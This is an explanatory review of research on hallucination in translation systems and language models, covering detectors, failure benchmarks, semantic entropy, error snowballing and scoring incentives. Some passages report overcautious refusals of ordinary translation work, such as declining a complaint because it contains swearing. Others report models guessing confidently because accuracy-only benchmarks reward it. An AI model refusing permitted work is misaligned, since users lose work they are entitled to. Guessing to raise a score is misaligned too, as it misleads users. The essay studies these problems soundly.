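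Training with both terms lowered the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%, a reduction of 96%. The first term alone lowered it only to 0.078%. The second alone raised it to 3.6%, almost entirely because of Russian, where the model hallucinated on 83,836 of about 470,000 sentences. This probably happened because the ratio can improve while both translations become less probable, which can make other bad outputs more probable.

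The training used no pairs for Spanish, French or Italian, but the average hallucination rate for these languages also fell, from 0.273% to 0.030%, or by 89%. The model must therefore have learned something that is not specific to one target language. Translation quality fell slightly, but mixing in general translation examples restored most of it.

The size of the reduction depends on the detector's threshold. With a looser threshold, the rate fell from 1.07% to 0.27%, a reduction of 75%. The same detector had also selected the training pairs, so the model may partly have learned to produce translations that the detector does not flag. A separate test for repeated phrases confirmed the improvement but provides little evidence about detached hallucinations. Between 58% and 86% of the original hallucinations were oscillatory, depending on the language.

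Tang and colleagues say that systems based on language models are at higher risk of hallucination than conventional ones. In their own results, however, the conventional system NLLB averaged a hallucination rate of 1.74%, nearly 14 times that of ALMA, which is based on a language model, on the same text. Chinese accounts for 93% of NLLB's hallucinations, but even without it, NLLB hallucinated between three and four times as often as ALMA.

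They also looked for sentences that cause hallucinations in every language and found little overlap. Of 202 sentences that led to hallucinations in Czech, 17 also did so in Chinese. Only about one would be expected to fail in both if the failures were unrelated, so some sentences are evidently riskier than others, even though most failures are specific to one target language. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made hallucinations more likely in some languages and not in others.

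### A benchmark made of failures

Current language models make very few errors on older collections of hallucinations. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a harder collection, HalloMTBench, from sentences on which recent models had failed.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each translated about four million English sentences into 11 widely used languages. Three other language models judged the 16 million translations, and professional linguists checked those that at least two of the three had flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, about one in 3,000 translations. The source sentences of these hallucinations became the benchmark.

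Seventeen models then translated the selected sentences. Most hallucinated on 33% to 58% of them, and one small translation model, Seed-X-PPO-7B, on 84%. These rates apply to sentences on which the same model or another had already failed. On the unselected text, the rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for sources of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest for sources of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

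The ranking of the models is also uncertain. The settings made output nearly deterministic, so the four models that supplied the failures would tend to repeat their mistakes, which puts them at a disadvantage. On the other hand, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the judges and had two of the three lowest rates. The judges agreed with the linguists on 94% of invented additions and nearly all other errors, but Wu and colleagues measured agreement only on confirmed hallucinations. These figures show that the judges rarely miss the kinds of error they had already found, but they don't measure false alarms.

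About two thirds of the failures from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were in the wrong language, often Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese. Most of Qwen3-Max's failures added content that was not in the source. When translating a sentence about getting a television box for upstairs, it added in Chinese that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

### Refusals, blank output and commentary

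Tests on widely used languages miss the worst failures. In their study of pandemic texts, Bansal and colleagues found that in 2026 some language models often produced no translation for Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, usually explaining that it did not know the language well enough. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned nothing for 55% of the sentences when translating into Dinka and 79% when translating into Kanuri. When GPT-4o and Claude did translate into Fulfulde, they sometimes repeated the same few syllables over and over.

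A refusal is useless as a translation, but the reader knows at once that something is missing. Gemini attempted the Dinka sentences that Claude declined, and evaluators gave many of its translations the lowest possible rating. A model can therefore have a low rate of invented content because it refuses often, and counting refusals as hallucinations would hide the difference between refusing and inventing.

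Other failures are harder for a user to interpret. GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani Kurdish when asked for Kurmanji, which uses a different script. OpenAI's content filters blocked more than a quarter of the translations from Lingala into English. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the models had produced hateful text or the filters had misjudged harmless text. They did see racist or violent hallucinations, for example in the M2M models' Tamil.

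GPT-4o translated a Fulfulde remark about fever into a call to prayer. The error resembles the prophecies Google Translate produced in 2018, but one example is not enough to show that religious text dominates the model's Fulfulde training data.

Google Translate had the best scores for most of the languages in this study, and the language models rarely matched it or Microsoft's translator on low-resource ones. Yet *Recovered in Translation* (2026) cites the WMT24++ evaluation, in which leading language models beat Google Translate and DeepL on every language pair covered. The results may differ because the two evaluations chose different languages, and because Bansal and colleagues used small, cheap versions of Gemini and Claude and ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off.

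Models may also decline to translate a sentence because of its content. Vasileva and Sim describe one that would not translate a complaint about opening a file because the complaint contained swearing, and offered to help with a politer version. Others cited threats or copyrighted material. Some models add remarks, such as "Certainly!" before the translation. Given only "1/3" to translate into Japanese, one model explained that a fraction needs no translation, then supplied one. Such remarks are harmless in a chat window, but software that passes the output straight to a reader will include them in the text.

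### When an addition is an explanation

Human translators sometimes add words on purpose. A British reader knows that "A&E" is a hospital's emergency department, but an Italian reader probably doesn't. Vasileva and Sim found a translation that replaces "A&E" with the ordinary Italian term for an emergency room. Another spells out "NSW" as New South Wales, and a third turns "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's shop. Translators call this explicitation, and Vasileva and Sim count all three as good translations.

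The first two additions state only what the abbreviations already mean. "Al's shop" adds information, because Al's could be a bar or a friend's house, and only the context can show which is meant. Adding North Korea to the sentence about a missile program is similar, since the translator model makes explicit what the writer probably meant. Whether that is legitimate depends on whether the surrounding text identifies the country and whether the writer left the name out deliberately. A detector that processes one sentence at a time cannot check either.

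Other small additions cannot be justified in this way. In the Italian translations that Vasileva and Sim examined, a view of the sea became "breathtaking" and a large colour screen became "large and bright". Nothing in the source implies that the view is breathtaking or the screen bright, although both phrases are typical of advertisements.

To find such additions, they used a program that matches the words of a translation to those of the source, and flagged any two or more consecutive words without a match. On 197 English-Italian translations, it found 17 of the 22 additions that people had marked and missed the other five, which were one word long. It also raised 59 false alarms. Many came from ordinary differences between the languages, as when Italian needs three words for the English "get". Only three were strictly explicitation, so legitimate explanations were a small part of the problem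 in this sample. The sample came from 2023 models, however, and Vasileva and Sim found their clearest examples of such explanations in the output of newer ones.

Language models might judge these cases better, because they can take meaning and context into account. Vasileva and Sim summarize a 2024 study in which Kenza Benkirane and colleagues asked language models to find the hallucinations in *HalOmi*, the collection that Dale and colleagues annotated. The language models outperformed BLASER on widely used languages and roughly matched it on low-resource ones. But all the translations in *HalOmi* come from a conventional system, so the result doesn't show that language models can recognize the subtler additions that other language models make.

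### From frequency to cause

Counting failures can show that low-resource languages have more of them, provided that the same detector works about equally well in each language. The count alone does not establish that the lack of data is the cause, because low-resource languages often also have noisier sentence pairs, and many are less similar to English or use a script that the model has rarely seen.

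SMaLL100 hallucinated far less than its teacher in low-resource languages, but the cause is unclear. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that its design makes it rely more on the source. Its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12, and the instruction about the target language goes to the encoder. Its developers also trained it on the same amount of text for every language pair, instead of far more for the common ones. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. Guerreiro and colleagues support their explanation with the model's higher source contribution, but their detector measures the same thing, so this is not independent evidence.

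Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models mix up languages, but their evidence has the same problem. They compare DeepSeek-V3, which often failed on Arabic, with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, which failed mostly on Vietnamese. Comparing two models cannot separate the effect of this training from their other differences, and the failures did not simply get worse in Arabic.

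Intervening inside a model gives better evidence. *Finding the Translation Switch* reports experiments on Gemma 2, a small Google model, with a tool that breaks the network's internal vectors into thousands of components called features. The researchers looked for features that were active in most translation requests and had a consistent effect on the network. Doubling the strength of one such feature lowered the hallucination rate in English-Chinese translation from 19% to 10%. It also lowered the English-Japanese rate from 31% to 18%, although the researchers had identified the feature from Chinese examples alone. Switching off a group of these features in one layer raised the English-Chinese rate by 48 percentage points.

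Because only the feature's strength changed, the feature must affect how often this model fails. However, the study counts empty output, refusals and replies in the wrong language as hallucinations. Strengthening the feature also made the model more likely to begin with a phrase that introduces a translation, so the feature seems to control whether the model starts translating at all. The experiments give no reason to think the feature would keep a model from adding Tmall to a sentence it is otherwise translating correctly.

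## Which diagnoses hold when a language model answers without a source

Readers can check a translation or a summary against its source text, but they have to check a chatbot's answer to a factual question against facts about the world. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami and praises his novels about alienation. The winner was Jon Fosse, but the answer is fluent, on topic and partly true, because Murakami does write such novels.

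A translation detached from its source has no direct counterpart when a language model answers without a source. The closest would be an answer unrelated to the question, but the Murakami answer does address the question. It is more like the names and dates that summarizers add to news articles, although a summarizer can leave such details out, while an answer from memory consists of little else. If a hallucination is content that the input does not support, then the correct answer, "Jon Fosse", is also a hallucination, because the question doesn't mention him. A definition that covers answers from memory therefore has to refer to what is true.

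### One definition or several causes

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* argues that a single definition can cover both cases. Anyone who tests for hallucination has to specify a reference world (an article, a database, the position in a chess game), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for deciding which source wins when two conflict. For an input x, these choices make every claim c true, false or unknown. An output y then counts as a hallucination if

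T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y

where T is the function that assigns the three labels. For a summary, the reference world is the article, and the model sees all of it. For the Nobel question, it is the official record of prizes, and the model sees none of it.

The policy on whether a text or real-world facts take priority matters when the two disagree. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that he is fictional and has none. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes priority, but correct if real-world facts do.

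The definition is less helpful with additions. If a summary adds a claim that the article neither supports nor contradicts, the claim is unknown rather than false, so it is not a hallucination. An evaluator can make it count as one by adding a rule that the article is complete, as the paper does in its summary example. Researchers who disagreed about true but unsupported additions would still disagree, but they would have to state which rule they were using.

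The paper reserves the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. It excludes cases where a model has signs of uncertainty but its training has rewarded confident answers. However, the formal definition considers only the claims in the output, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, take the opposite view and consider it unhelpful to put errors with different mechanisms into one broad category. They study only what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may give the correct answer, the G12C form of the protein KRAS, on one attempt and wrongly give the G12D form on the next, with only the random seed changed. Farquhar and colleagues treat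 consistent errors learned from bad data, falsehoods that earn a reward, and failures of reasoning as separate problems.

The two positions are partly compatible. A common definition clarifies what a benchmark measures, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* also uses it to predict where a remedy will work. For example, giving a model access to documents should help when the missing facts are written down somewhere, but not when the model misjudges what a program will do. The division by cause is more useful, however, for comparing language models with translation systems. A false translation learned from a repeated training pair resembles a consistent error, and a hallucination that disappears when researchers switch on dropout resembles a confabulation.

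### Uncertainty about meaning

Entropy over tokens was a weak sign of hallucination in translation and summarization, partly because a model can be unsure how to phrase something it has right. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues developed, tries to remove the uncertainty about phrasing. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
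2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. A language model, in this case GPT-3.5, judges whether they do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group C, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy over groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(C | x) log P(C | x)

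When a company doesn't disclose its model's probabilities, semantic entropy can be estimated from the share of samples in each group. Suppose ten answers about sotorasib are all worded differently, but six mean G12C and four mean G12D. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, while grouping them by meaning gives 0.67. If all ten meant G12C, the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be zero. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detectors, divides semantic entropy by its maximum, here 2.30, which would turn 0.67 into 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

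Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 79.0 for finding wrong answers, compared with 69.1 for ordinary entropy. Asking a model whether its own answer was true, after showing it several alternatives, scored 69.8. A classifier trained on the models' internal vectors scored 68.7 and got worse when the questions differed from its training examples, much like the translation detectors trained on artificial errors.

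Some of the questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. A model that is accurate with a source can therefore be unreliable without one.

Semantic entropy can group answers incorrectly. One model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these into separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. It also depends on each answer making a single point, so for biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had to split the text into separate claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy again did better than asking the model directly, but this test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

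Later researchers have worked mainly on reducing the computation that sampling requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to estimate semantic entropy with much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling by training a simple linear model to predict semantic entropy from the language model's internal vectors.

The link between uncertainty and error therefore also holds in language models, and the methods that use it to detect errors have improved. Their main weakness is still confident errors, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero.

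### Building on an earlier mistake

Wang and Sennrich suspected that translation models rely too much on the words they have already generated. Likewise, when a language model generates a long answer, each new claim has to fit the earlier text, including any false claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Muru Zhang and colleagues that named this effect snowballing. In that study, models made a mistake early on and then generated text to justify it, even though they could identify it as false when it was presented alone.

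Chakrabarti had models from three families write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after an unsupported one as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. It made unsupported claims about 29% of the time after a supported claim, and so about 50% of the time after an unsupported one.

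Some topics are harder than others, which would produce such a pattern even if claims had no effect on each other. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the ratio stayed above 1. But difficulty also varies within an answer. A biography might describe a famous career accurately and then get several obscure childhood details wrong, without one error causing the next.

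An intervention provides stronger evidence. A more capable model read along while the answer was being generated and gave its own probability for each possible next token. The gap between the two models for a token v is

gap(v) = log P(v | answering model) − log P(v | stronger model)

A token with a probability of 0.4 in one model and 0.1 in the other has a gap of 1.39. At positions where the models diverged strongly, Chakrabarti made tokens with unusual gaps less probable while keeping the average gap the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. Applying the change only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would otherwise have followed.

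This shows that an answer containing a false claim can recover, but not quite that the false claim was causing the later ones, because the adjustment uses the stronger model's knowledge, which could remove false claims whatever their cause. Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling rather than a practical method. A cleaner test would replace the first false claim with a true one and let the model continue without help.

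The study's title also needs careful reading, because only the relative increase in the rate of unsupported claims over the course of an answer got worse with model size. On one set of questions, this increase rose from 14% to 153% as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while the rate at the start of an answer fell from 63% to 11%. Over the whole answer, 75% of the largest model's claims were supported, compared with 37% of the smallest model's.

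Entropy followed much the same pattern as in summaries, where it was higher at the first unsupported word and then returned to normal. In Chakrabarti's models, entropy rose at the start of a false claim and halved within one token, while disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series. These later claims were nearly four times as common, so a detector based on semantic entropy would be weakest on most of the errors in these answers.

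Errors probably accumulate in language models as they did in translation models. It is less clear that exposure bias, in the strict sense, is responsible. Chakrabarti attributes the accumulation to generating text one token at a time rather than to training. But the study did not vary the training, so it can't rule out that training on correct preceding text makes the accumulation worse.

### Which answer the model gives

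A correct translation can be worded in many ways, so each wording may be less probable than an empty output or a stock phrase. A short factual answer has fewer wordings, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the model assigns the highest probability to the correct meaning, choosing the meaning that most samples share would usually give the right answer. This method is close to minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility that recognizes paraphrases.

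Choosing the most probable answer doesn't help when the model has no information. If it gives each of 365 possible birthdays about the same probability, the most probable date is hardly better than a random one. Search and sampling can matter for confabulations where the correct answer is already the most probable one, but they can't supply a missing fact.

Sampling has some effect on accuracy. Chakrabarti cites earlier work in which settings that made text more varied also made it less factual. When Chakrabarti repeated the analysis of successive claims using the most likely token at every step, false claims still raised the risk of further ones, so the accumulation does not depend on random sampling. However, this method does not find the mode, the most probable complete answer, so the test provides little evidence about it.

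The beam search curse matters little for chatbots, which usually sample their answers. Comparing several samples did carry over, mainly as a way to detect errors. Minimum Bayes risk decoding has to return one of its candidates even if no two of them agree, whereas a chatbot can decline to answer when its samples disagree.

### Facts that appear only once

Language models can presumably learn falsehoods from false statements on the web, just as translation models learned false translations from false sentence pairs. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model will make factual errors even if its training text contains none.

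Their argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Any language model can serve as a crude classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. Let m be the share of mistakes this classifier makes on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − c

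The error rate is the probability that the model writes something false. V is the number of possible valid statements, and E is the number of possible false ones. The last term, c, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass the classifier with those statements' share of the training text.

For example, if a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is true and 364 are false. The threshold in the proof is 1/E, here 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so m is 0.5. Since no date passes the threshold, c is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

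The theorem allows a model to make no errors by always answering "I don't know". Such a model would give that reply far more probability than it has in the training text, so c would be large and the lower limit on errors would disappear. The result therefore applies to models that have only learned to predict text, not to chatbots that have had further training.

A related theorem shows that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The intuition is that when many facts of some kind appear only once, many others of that kind probably don't appear at all. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

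Memorization plays a different role here than in translation. A translation model can work out most sentences from its knowledge of the two languages, so a memorized reference is often a sign of an odd or faulty sentence pair. A birthday can't be worked out from general rules, so a model can know it only by memorizing it, and hallucinations arise because the model has memorized too little. The finding that memorized sentences are fragile when someone adds a word has no obvious counterpart for such facts. Feldman's theory that learners need to memorize rare examples applies very well, and so does Dankers and colleagues' result that leaving memorized sentences out of the training data generally increased hallucination.

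The diagnosis that bad training targets encourage hallucination seems to carry over more directly. Models trained on XSum's reference summaries learned to add details they had no basis for. Chakrabarti cites a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which further training a pretrained language model on facts that were new to it encouraged hallucination. In both cases, the model learns to imitate text containing information it does not have, though all of that information may be true.

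Kalai and colleagues' proofs concern idealized models and don't show how many of a chatbot's errors involve rare facts. Models also get facts wrong that they can state correctly on other occasions, as the sotorasib example shows, so missing knowledge can't explain every error.

### When someone supplies a document

This diagnosis of translation errors depends on measuring how much the source contributes to an answer, so it does not apply when a language model answers without a source. It can apply once someone adds a document, for example by connecting the model to a search engine, because the model can then draw on both the document and what it learned in training.

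A user's question can conflict with the retrieved text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* describes a user who asks for the capital of Freedonia, an invented country from a Marx Brothers film, as if it were a real place on the east coast, above New York. A search returns a page saying that the country is fictional and has no capital, but the model names a capital and gives it a coastal location. This resembles a translation that ignores its source, except that here the user's question helped to mislead the model.

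*SEReDeEP* (2025) addresses this setting with a detector that combines semantic entropy with signals from the supplied context and the model's own parameters. It has a similar purpose to the earlier translation detectors, which also separated what came from the source from what came from elsewhere. Chakrabarti also cites a 2025 study of long summaries that links their declining faithfulness to changes in attention.

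The detection approach thus carried over from translation to tasks that supply a source document. There is less evidence about the mechanism. As in translation, a working detector does not show whether weak use of the document causes the error or results from it.

A different internal signal may be more relevant when a model answers from memory. Chakrabarti cites work by Javier Ferrando, who also helped develop ALTI+, and colleagues on internal features that represent whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. These features influence whether the model hallucinates or refuses to answer, an option that conventional translation systems lack.

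### Guessing and declining

Translation systems have to output something for every source. Their training data had no examples of declining to translate a difficult sentence, and an empty output was an accident of the probabilities rather than a decision. BLEU gave no credit for an empty translation, while a bad guess could share a few words with the reference. Chatbots can decline to answer, as Claude did for most of the Dinka sentences it was asked to translate.

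Without a source, language models often guess rather than answer "I don't know". When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three were wrong. ChatGPT gave a term from statistics, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a group-buying scheme. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess can raise a model's score and cannot lower it.

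On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer much more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model is right with probability p, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when

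p > L / (1 + L)

With a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. With a 3-point penalty, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini under this scoring.

They also tested a simple way to reduce guessing on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. The change would therefore lower the models' scores under ordinary scoring, although many users might welcome it.

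The incentive to guess is the main explanation that translation research lacked. It explains why a model gives a bad answer when a missing fact or an early mistake has left it without a good one. The evidence for it is partly indirect, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guessed.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, has a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

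wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

so correct answers are left out entirely. The firm's figures from October and November 2026 vary widely. Those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

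| Model | Effort | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

In *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) accordingly called Gemini 4 Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. But the rate isn't the chance that a given answer is false. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a rate of 80% gets 8 questions in 100 wrong, while one that answers 40% correctly and has a rate of 20% gets 12 wrong. The rate also excludes lucky guesses because they count as correct answers.

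Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the difference. At maximum effort it had both the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore got about 12% of all questions wrong and left about 9% without a full answer, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%, presumably because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, though it likely knows far less than the large models.

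Models can also become less likely to guess without losing accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was slightly more accurate than its predecessor and had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92%. These figures predate the benchmark's October revision, which removed questions that had become too easy, so they are not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.
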